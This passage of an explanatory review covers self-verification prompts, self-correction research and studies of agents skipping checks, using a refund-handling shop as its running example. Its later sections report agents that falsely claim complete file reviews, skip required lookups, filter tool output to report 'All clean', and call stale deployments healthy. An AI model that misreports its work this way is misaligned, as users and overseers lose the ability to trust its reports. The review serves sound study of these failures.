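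Anthropic later added a note to the article recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. Following that advice changes where the model reasons. The note does not mention the checks, which a developer can put just as easily in a prompt for a model with extended thinking.

### The closing checklist in PIVOT

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that gives an agent four instructions for long tasks: plan before using any tools, compare progress with the plan every three rounds of tool calls, change approach after a failed call, and verify the answer before giving it. Under the last instruction, the model must reread the request, list every requirement in it, and mark each one as satisfied or not. It then fixes what it can and notes what is missing, without discarding the rest of its work.

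They tested this on 120 travel-planning tasks with five models. The full system beat an ordinary agent with every model, from 28.3 to 39.8 points for the weakest and from 86.0 to 89.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. They then removed one instruction at a time:

| Removed instruction | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Final verification | 13.3 |
| Planning | 11.4 |
| Change of approach after a failure | 10.8 |
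| Regular comparison with the plan | 4.2 |

A closing checklist would probably add less than the 13.3 points to an ordinary prompt. Without the checklist, four of the five models did worse than the ordinary agent, which had none of the four instructions, so the other three instructions seem to depend on it. One reason is that the verification step also identifies the unmet requirements for the rest of the system to repair. Zhang and colleagues did not test the checklist by itself.

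They do have a good explanation for why a check at this point helps. In 27 of 112 failed attempts, a simple rule-based check found that the travel plan contradicted something in the request or the tool results. In all 27, the agent had looked up the correct value earlier but wrote the wrong one when writing the final plan. With ordinary extended thinking, the models did all their thinking in their first turn, and in 99.2% of cases they did none while writing the plan. On one trip to Beijing, the customer wanted a return flight landing between 11:00 and 15:00, but the agent chose one landing at 10:10. With the checklist, the agent caught the error and switched to a flight landing at 11:55.

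Still, the models missed many of their own errors. On a set of shopping tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 50.8% as an ordinary agent and 55.8% with PIVOT. With feedback from the benchmark's software on which requirements it had failed, it scored 98.3%. It could fix nearly all of its mistakes once it had this feedback, so the weakness was in checking for them.

### Fields filled by rote and checks left off the list

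A model can fill in a field without doing the work. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used software to check replies for features such as bullet lists and code blocks. The software looked only for the markers around a code block, and in 82.4% of the replies that passed this check, the block was empty. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%.

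A model can easily write "Every fact comes from a record: true" by rote. Fields that require specific content are harder to fill that way, so the shop does better to ask for the purchase date and an order number than for a statement that the model has checked the date. The form should also keep the line for facts the model could not establish, because a model that can't open the order record might otherwise make up a date to fill the field.

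A form can also omit a check that matters. Suppose the shop starts selling some headphones as final sale and adds this to its policy but not to its form. The model might fill in every line correctly and still recommend a refund that the policy forbids. An evaluator who counted skipped checks against the form would find none. PIVOT's checklist avoids this problem because the model draws up the list from each request, but the model may then leave something out. Parlant combines the two approaches in a message form with fixed fields and room for up to three points that the model considers important.

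A JSON form can also lower a weaker model's accuracy, as it did for GPT-4o mini. *Capacity, Not Format* compared a long JSON form for mathematics problems with a prose prompt that requested the same analysis. On hard problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a simple request to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose and 52.5% with the form. Many of its replies to the form ran out of tokens before the end. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss, similar to the result in Lee and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts, and none of the models lost a significant amount on easy problems. Ye, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering* that structure can also help with instructions that run against a model's habits. The format probably matters little for a simple refund, but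 a shop that uses a small model for complicated claims could write its questions as prose.

### Compliance as instructions multiply

Adding checks to an incomplete list has a drawback, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models met requirements 98.7% of the time on average when they received them one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when it received 19 together. The drop is much larger for some instructions than for others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction, but only 20% and 2% of the time when they received five others with it.

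Small failure rates also add up. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid, and counted the essays that broke none of them:

| Essays that followed every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
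| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If failures are independent, the chances of following each rule multiply, as they do over 25 answers to the same question. A model that follows each rule 96.5% of the time would follow every rule in a list of three about 90% of the time and every rule in a list of 40 about 24% of the time, close to Sonnet 5's result. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, except where two instructions depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

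Vasileva used harder instructions and saw the decline much sooner. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% full compliance at seven instructions, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Many of these instructions, such as exact word counts, require the model to keep track of something throughout its reply. Models were much better at following instructions that take a single decision, such as including a certain word. Looking up a purchase date is closer to the second kind, so a refund gate with three checks should be well within a current model's ability, but nobody in these studies measured that directly.

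When models are given too many instructions, their errors are mostly omissions. Kutomanov describes a test in which 20 models had to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. The best model included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions when the number of words was high. A very long gate can therefore cause the skipped checks it is meant to prevent.

Rearranging the prompt does not reliably help. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models followed later items in a list more often, but nearly all models got worse beyond 15 items. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Vasileva found that asking for a plan first gave no consistent benefit over a control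 with the same token limit. Having the model check and revise its reply raised the number of instructions it could follow by only one or two.

Giving the model fewer instructions at a time works better. *What Prompts Don't Say* suggests leaving out requirements that the model already meets by default. Parlant's guideline step similarly gives the model that writes the message only the guidelines that apply at that moment. The shop could do the same in ordinary code by adding the final-sale question only when the order contains a final-sale item.

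## What a model can catch when it checks its own answer

The last three lines of the shop's form make the model check a recommendation it has just written. In PIVOT, a similar check caught some errors and missed many others. When a model revises its own answer without new outside information, researchers call this self-correction. It can fix a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

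### Why the same mistake comes back

Suppose the model reads "about a month ago", never opens the order record and recommends approval. If the shop then asks it to check its answer, it rereads the message. The message doesn't contain the purchase date, so rereading it won't reveal that the purchase was 34 days ago. The model also checks the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so anything false it learned in training will probably mislead it both times.

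The draft also influences what the model writes next, as any earlier text does, so a draft that argues for approval makes a second approval more likely.

Self-correction works best on chance slips, which are mistakes the model doesn't usually make. If a model subtracts dates correctly nine times out of ten but this time wrote 24 instead of 34, it will probably get 34 when it redoes the subtraction from scratch.

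### The break-even point

If a check catches 40% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones, and the model corrects every error it catches, checking can raise or lower accuracy depending on how many answers were right at first. If the model first gets 60 of 100 refund requests right, the check fixes 16 of the 40 wrong answers and overturns 6 of the 60 right ones, leaving 70 right. If the model first gets 90 right, the same check fixes 4 and overturns 9, leaving 85.

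In general, let p be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the check fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × h

The check helps when c / h is greater than p / (1 − p), or equivalently when p is below c / (c + h). This checker breaks even at 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and points out how quickly it tightens. To break even at 75% initial accuracy, the check must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the required ratio is 19, so a checker that spoils more than one right answer in 19 does harm even if it fixes every error.

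Repeating the check doesn't solve this problem. If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges on c / (c + h), according to the derivation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). With the checker above, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would rise to 70%, then 75%, and eventually 80%, while a model that starts at 90% would fall to 85%, then 82.5%, and eventually 80%.

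Models don't correct every error they catch. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) treats c as the share of errors the check catches multiplied by the share of those the model corrects. If the model corrected only half of the errors it caught, c would fall to 20% and the break-even point to 67%.

A strong model may gain little from checking its own answers. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder. At DeepSeek's rates, the check would lower accuracy if it changed more than about 1.1% of right answers to wrong ones. Telling a model to be stricter may not help much. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones when researchers changed the prompt.

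### Chain-of-Verification

One way to make a check more independent is to hide the draft from it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. When the user requested politicians born in New York, the draft included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model plans questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
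3. The model answers those questions. It gave Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model revises the draft in light of the answers, which removed both names.

The model had the right birthplaces but did not use them when it wrote the list. On similar list questions, only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B, an open model, gave in its drafts were correct. When asked a separate question about each name, it answered about 70% correctly.

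Dhuliawala and colleagues varied how much the model could see in the third step. In the simplest version, it planned and answered the questions in a single reply, with the draft in view. In other versions, it saw only the questions, all together or one per prompt. In the most elaborate version, it also compared each answer with the draft, in a separate prompt, before revising.

| Llama 65B | Correct names in lists | Factual accuracy of biographies |
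|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29% | 60.8 |
| Questions answered together, without the draft | 36% | not tested |
| Questions answered one by one, without the draft | 32% | 63.7 |
| One by one, plus a separate comparison | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks, which fits the idea that a model tends to copy its earlier mistakes when it can see them. The figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from a 2023 model that did not reason by default. Much of the gain also came from deleting names. In the best version for lists, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The shop can't benefit from deleting answers because it has to recommend either for or against a refund.

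The wording of the questions mattered too. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions, and in some examples the model agreed with whatever fact the question contained. The shop's line "every fact comes from a record" works as a yes/no question, and the model answers it with the draft in view. A separate prompt that asks "What purchase date does the order record give?" would avoid both problems.

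Hiding the draft during the check cannot help if the model has the fact wrong. The model would give the same wrong birthplace in the draft and the check, so the check would seem to confirm it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of the method when used without outside data.

### Self-correction without an answer key

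Several early papers reported large gains from having models review their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of those gains depended on the answer key. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. The review therefore never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so h was zero and the review could not lower accuracy. This method only works when the correct answer is already known, and then the model isn't needed.

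Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again, for up to two rounds:

| Accuracy | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Reviews stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
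| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The worst result came from multiple-choice questions whose wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues think the request to review pushed GPT-3.5 towards a different option. GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K fits the break-even calculation. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 had only 9 wrong answers to fix among its 200 problems, and that the first review must have changed between 8 and 17 of the 191 right answers to wrong ones.

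Weak first prompts produced another kind of apparent gain. In one constrained writing task, the review prompt contained requirements that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the score on the first attempt rose to 81.8, and the review then lowered it to 75.1. A shop should likewise state the 30-day limit in the first prompt rather than leave it for the review.

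### What newer models gain

Self-correction no longer always fails. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro, and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and reviewing removed about 66% of the errors on average. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, however, Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

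This is fairly encouraging for the shop because it is easy to check whether 34 days is over a 30-day limit. It is much harder to check by rereading whether scratched headphones can be resold.

Results from open-weight models are less favourable. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them on reading comprehension, GSM8K and questions about cause and correlation. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. The best result on GSM8K was a gain of 25.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 381 wrong answers but changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones. Zhang also compared five review prompts on the reading task. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they fixed.

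Some of the reported gains may come from recovering missing answers rather than from reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer gets no marks, and a review gives it another chance to state one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer. Where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, accuracy usually changed more because answers became readable or unreadable than because the model really changed its answer. In small tests of two much larger models, all of the gain, up to 27.5 points, came from changes in whether answers were readable. Zhang also marked unreadable answers as wrong, so part of Llama's large gain may have the same cause.

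Recent commercial models still change some right answers to wrong ones when they review them. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models choose between computer system designs using a simulator with a planted flaw, then review their choice. The review helped the strongest models return to correct designs they had rejected, but it introduced new errors in several others. Models often identified the flaw and still chose the wrong design, much as a refund model might write "34 days" and still approve the refund.

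### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

A model may miss an error in its own reply that it would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with the same words, and the model continued from there.

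Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the rate of recovering from errors was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for errors in a user's message. With this average "blind spot", a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 in its own reply. The models could clearly fix many of the errors they left alone. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap.

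Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical training examples for these models showed polished answers and rarely included a mistake followed by its correction. After further training on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, one model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it is weak evidence of how often models miss their own natural ones. When Tsui presented models' natural errors to them as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting the shop's draft to a fresh copy of the model as a colleague's work might therefore catch a few more errors, but it would probably still miss most.

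### Training a model to check

Training a model to check its own answers can make it better at checking them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One method rewarded a model for solving problems. The other showed the model its own solutions, half right and half wrong, and rewarded it only for judging them correctly.

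| Correct judgements of another model's solutions | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their checking. In the largest model, it helped almost as much as training on checking did, so the difference may shrink as models grow. Surprisingly, models trained only on checking were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The largest model scored 38.4% when trained on checking and 38.9% when trained on solving, and the version trained on checking used about a quarter as many tokens.

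Even after this training, the best checker misjudged about three solutions in ten. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics. Nobody has shown that the training would help a model detect that it had not opened an inspection note.

### How often a recheck changes anything

Reasoning models check their work even when the prompt has no gate. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label every step in the reasoning of four open models on competition mathematics. At least about a third of the steps were reflections, and a large share of those rechecked an earlier result. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models reflected more on easier problems, where they presumably had less to correct.

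Rechecks can be useful even when they confirm most results, because a perfect checker would confirm nine results in ten if nine in ten were right. To find out what the rechecks contributed, Long and colleagues used software to interrupt each one as it began, inserting a sentence that told the model the result needed no further checking. They also tried interrupting only when similar past rechecks had rarely found an error.

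| Average over five benchmarks | Accuracy, all rechecks stopped | Length | Accuracy, selective | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

The rechecks used roughly an eighth of the tokens and added about two points of accuracy. A minority of them seem to have produced most of that benefit, since the selective method kept accuracy about the same. The selective method's small gains may be due to chance, as results on individual benchmarks moved by up to four points in either direction. It saved at most 16.8% of tokens. The paper's abstract gives this maximum as 20.3%, but that figure comes from stopping every recheck.

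This is a reason not to use a general instruction to "double-check everything" in a refund gate. A reasoning model will already recheck its subtraction, and the instruction may not change an answer it has already settled on. It is more useful to direct the model to something it has not yet looked at.

### When a check adds information

Redoing a calculation by a different method can expose a mistake that repeating the same steps might reproduce. For example, to check whether a refund request on 5 November falls within 30 days of a purchase on 2 October, the model could count the days between the two dates and get 34. It could then add 30 days to the purchase date, which gives 1 November as the last day for a refund. Both results put the request four days late, and an error in one calculation is unlikely to produce a matching error in the other. But both calculations start from 2 October,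 so neither would reveal that the model had copied the wrong purchase date.

A retrieved document can reveal that. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, flagging errors without supplying the correct reference value did not improve accuracy, because the model had no better value to use instead. Similarly, giving the refund model the order record is more useful than telling it that its date looks doubtful.

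A test run by software also gives the model outside information, though the test may be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a correct program that failed a test generated from an unreliable reference solution, which could have led the model to change working code. A sound test doesn't guarantee a repair either. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, models received detailed feedback on their mistakes, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 65% of its errors. The same model fixed nearly all of its mistakes when given feedback on PIVOT's shopping tasks, so how many errors a model repairs depends a lot on the task.

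A separate reviewer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first model and is good enough at the task. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with solutions from Llama 3.2, but Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4% with solutions from Mistral. Copies of the same model are weaker reviewers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems. The copies reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

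A model checking an answer may not use the evidence it is given. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, had six small vision models choose the best of their own answers to geometry problems, with and without the diagram. The diagram improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and lowered it for two of the models. A shop that uses photos to judge the condition of returned goods would need to test whether its model uses the photos when checking an answer.

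The shop could give a second model the policy, the order record and the inspection note, but not the first model's recommendation. Software could then compare the two recommendations and send any disagreement to an employee. Because the second recommendation would not replace the first, a mistake by the second model would take up employees' time but could not by itself turn a right answer into a wrong one.

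## Skipped checks and false reports of checks by AI agents

A lookup can correct a wrong purchase date only if the model carries it out. Whether the model did so is easiest to tell when it works as an agent, meaning it acts in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or querying the order system, and software performs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop ends when it writes a final reply.

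The software, not the model, logs the requests and results, so researchers can compare the log with the final reply to see which reported checks took place. They can't tell from the log whether the model used the text it received.

### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a company's servers, decide whether payment software was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work. Each job came with 100 to 519 files, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects.

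Each commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could hold all the files for a job, so those models did not have to leave any out for lack of space. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate model then read the report from each incomplete run and classified its statements about coverage. The researchers repeated this step eight times, and 91% of the reports received the same classification every time.

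| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and the type of misleading report also varied by model. Opus 5 described its coverage in all 61 of its incomplete runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 and disclosed the gap in 25. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of 100 runs, but didn't mention the gap in 54.

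In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Opus 5, by contrast, reported its reading honestly in one proof review. It gave the number of proofs it had read and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

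Leaving files unread led agents to miss defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, compared with 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete had an even higher miss rate, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Even so, the admission lets the reader know that someone still needs to check the work.

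Even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects. Nearly a fifth of them had read less than half of the lines. Others may have read a faulty passage without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly, then approved the proof and said that every step was justified.

These rates don't apply to every job. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with many folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. A refund that needs three lookups gives an agent much less reason to skip checks. The researchers also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

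Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause these false reports. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim of completion can earn the same reward as finished work, for much less effort. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

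### Lookups that agents skipped before acting

Agents also skip checks in short tasks that are much more like handling a refund. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turned written company procedures and similar manuals into 285 tasks in six fields, including hardware purchasing, airline cabin safety and retail. Three of the fields came from the τ-bench family of benchmarks. Each agent received the manual and a request. For example, an employee might ask for a new monitor, and the manual would require the agent to check stock before ordering one.

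Software then tested the log against a set of rules for that task. A language model had written these rules, so the researchers checked them by having it also write a separate description of what the manual allows. A logic solver searched for sequences of actions that only one of the two permitted, and the system repaired or discarded the tasks where it found any. The researchers also inspected the remaining tasks by hand.

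They ran every task five times with six models, most of them small. None of the models followed the manuals reliably, and the agents broke rules 10,895 times in all:

| Why the log failed a rule | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A required tool call was missing | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| A call that should come before or after another was missing | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
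| The agent met none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and calls in the wrong order account for hardly any. The 76% is a share of failures, not of required steps. It also includes calls that agents made with the wrong details, such as a different item number. The software checked only tool calls, so it would have counted an omission even if the agent had admitted it.

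Most of the missing calls were lookups. In the retail tasks, agents skipped 615 required item lookups and 357 required order lookups. In one of these tasks, a customer wanted to swap an item in an existing order. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups, found that the order could not be changed, and left it alone. Two smaller models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, looked up the order and immediately changed it, also in all five attempts.

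In the retail tasks that it completed correctly, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 lookups, while the other models averaged between 1.84 and 2.56. Gemma 4 always looked something up before changing anything in the retail tasks, yet it succeeded in only 28.8% of its attempts. An agent told only to "look up the details first" could open the customer's profile and never see the purchase date, which is another reason for a gate to name what the agent must check.

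All of these agents had the procedure in their input and still skipped steps it required. Anand and colleagues think prompting or further training could teach smaller models to look before they act, but they did not test either.

### Inventing a check and overstating one

An agent can report a check it never ran, such as by claiming to have read a file it never opened, or it can run a real check and claim more than the result showed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found both problems in real conversations between programmers and coding agents. To get clear examples, they looked for claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and found 339 to classify.

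One agent reported that it had added a tooltip, a small explanatory label, in seven places on a website. In one of those places, it had written only some preparatory code and never added the tooltip.

Another agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked". The remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." That line shows that the program ran, but it can also appear when there are errors, and a later check found one. A third agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a simple stand-in for the plugin's host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

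Evidence can also come from checking the wrong thing. One agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but it was still running the version from before the fix.

Overstatement was much more common than invention in this collection. Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or when, and another 21 misstated the result of a check. The way Yang and colleagues found their examples probably widened the difference, because a user will soon notice a plugin that hangs but may never notice that an agent left a file unread.

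To find out how common the problem is, the researchers drew a separate sample of 435 reports, most of which users had not necessarily challenged. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in the log, and 100 of those had two or more such claims. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. The conversations came from programmers who worked on public code and had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

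When a user challenged a claim, dealing with the error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes.

A shop needs different safeguards against the two kinds of error. Searching the log for a query can show that the agent invented its check of the order record. But if the agent queried the customer's previous order by mistake, the search would still find a query, so the software would also have to compare the order numbers. An agent that reads "light scratches on the left ear cup" and reports that the headphones are as good as new is harder still to catch, because someone has to judge whether the note supports the claim.

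Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, studied a narrower kind of false report, the claim that a job is finished. They had coding agents create new agents and extend or improve existing ones, then compared many of the final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones, about 15% altogether. This is lower than the 37% in the programmers' conversations, where a single unsupported detail was enough to count.

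In all nine of these reports, the agent claimed to have completed the checks. The records did not contradict any report in which an agent admitted partial failure. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a report such as "I could not open the inspection note" deserves more trust than one such as "all checks complete".

Coding agents delivered changes to existing products in 33 runs. In 13 of those runs, the modified product itself reported results that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation tool left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every test and still reported that its run was complete.

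### Tests that agents always ran

Some checks seem to have become routine. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents work through three-step programming tasks on small web applications. Dhuri could read from the log which commands two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, had run. Both ran the tests before their final message in every step (180 of 180 for Claude Code and 108 of 108 for Codex CLI).

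The agents worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with a one-page file of rules about matters such as money and passwords, and with a neutral file of the same length. They ran the tests every time under all three, so the rules file can't explain the habit. The tasks asked for new tests, which probably helped. The applications were also tiny, with main files of about 60 to 120 lines, so running the tests took little effort. The models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were newer than those Smyth and colleagues tested.

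Agents do not seem to skip every check they can. They may be more likely to skip long, tedious reading than a single command that gives a quick answer. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied the effort of a check while holding everything else fixed, but it fits the finding that agents made fewer false claims when working with simpler collections of files.

Agents could run their tests and still produce incorrect code. Dhuri had also written tests that were hidden from the agents. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete when the code passed fewer than half of these hidden tests, although its statement about its own tests was true. In one case, it correctly reported that all 17 of its own tests passed, but the code passed only one of the three hidden tests.

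The cause was a line in the rules file instructing the agent to require a unique key with certain requests, so that repeating a request would not, for example, charge a customer twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the application where the task had not asked for a key. Its own tests sent the key and passed, but the hidden tests failed because they did not send it. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of the rules, so it is debatable whether Codex CLI was wrong to call the work complete. The 11 steps also come from only four applications, because later steps inherited the problem from the first.

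The same thing can happen when a refund agent writes its own check. If it has misread the policy as allowing 30 working days, it can count the days correctly, compare the total with the wrong limit, and truthfully report that the request passed.

### What instructions changed

Vague wording may lead agents to skip some checks. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an apparent case in a coding assistant of the same name. Its prompt originally told the agent to "Run required checks; fix failures" before finishing. Sen reviewed 91 real tasks, ten of which involved changing code. In seven of those ten, the agent had skipped the programs that look for suspicious code and mismatched data types.

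Sen then rewrote the instruction to list the file types that trigger the check, give the exact command to run, and forbid the agent to finish without running it. The change is sensible, and it makes a skipped check easy to find by searching the log for the command. But Sen doesn't report how many checks were skipped after the change, so its effect is unknown.

Sen does give figures for another instruction, which told the agent to begin each task by reading a file of project rules. At first the agent did so 46% of the time. Sen moved the instruction to its own section and worded it as a command, and compliance improved in tests. In the 91 real tasks, however, the agent failed to read the file as instructed 92% of the time. It sometimes displayed the file with a general shell command instead of the required reading tool, so it may have seen the contents in some of the tasks Sen counted as failures.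 Sen then banned such workarounds, and compliance reached 100%, but again only in tests. Because the earlier improvement in tests did not carry over to real use, a shop should measure skipped checks in its real refund logs.

Wang and colleagues told a coding agent to write additional test cases and do a full run of the agent it was building, an instruction that resembles a gate. With this instruction, the average score over three attempts rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for an agent that translates scientific papers and from 29.6 to 31.2 for one that makes presentations. Scores varied so much between attempts that both gains could be due to chance, although the presentation scores became more consistent. The scores measured how well the finished agents worked, so they don't show whether the instruction reduced false reports.

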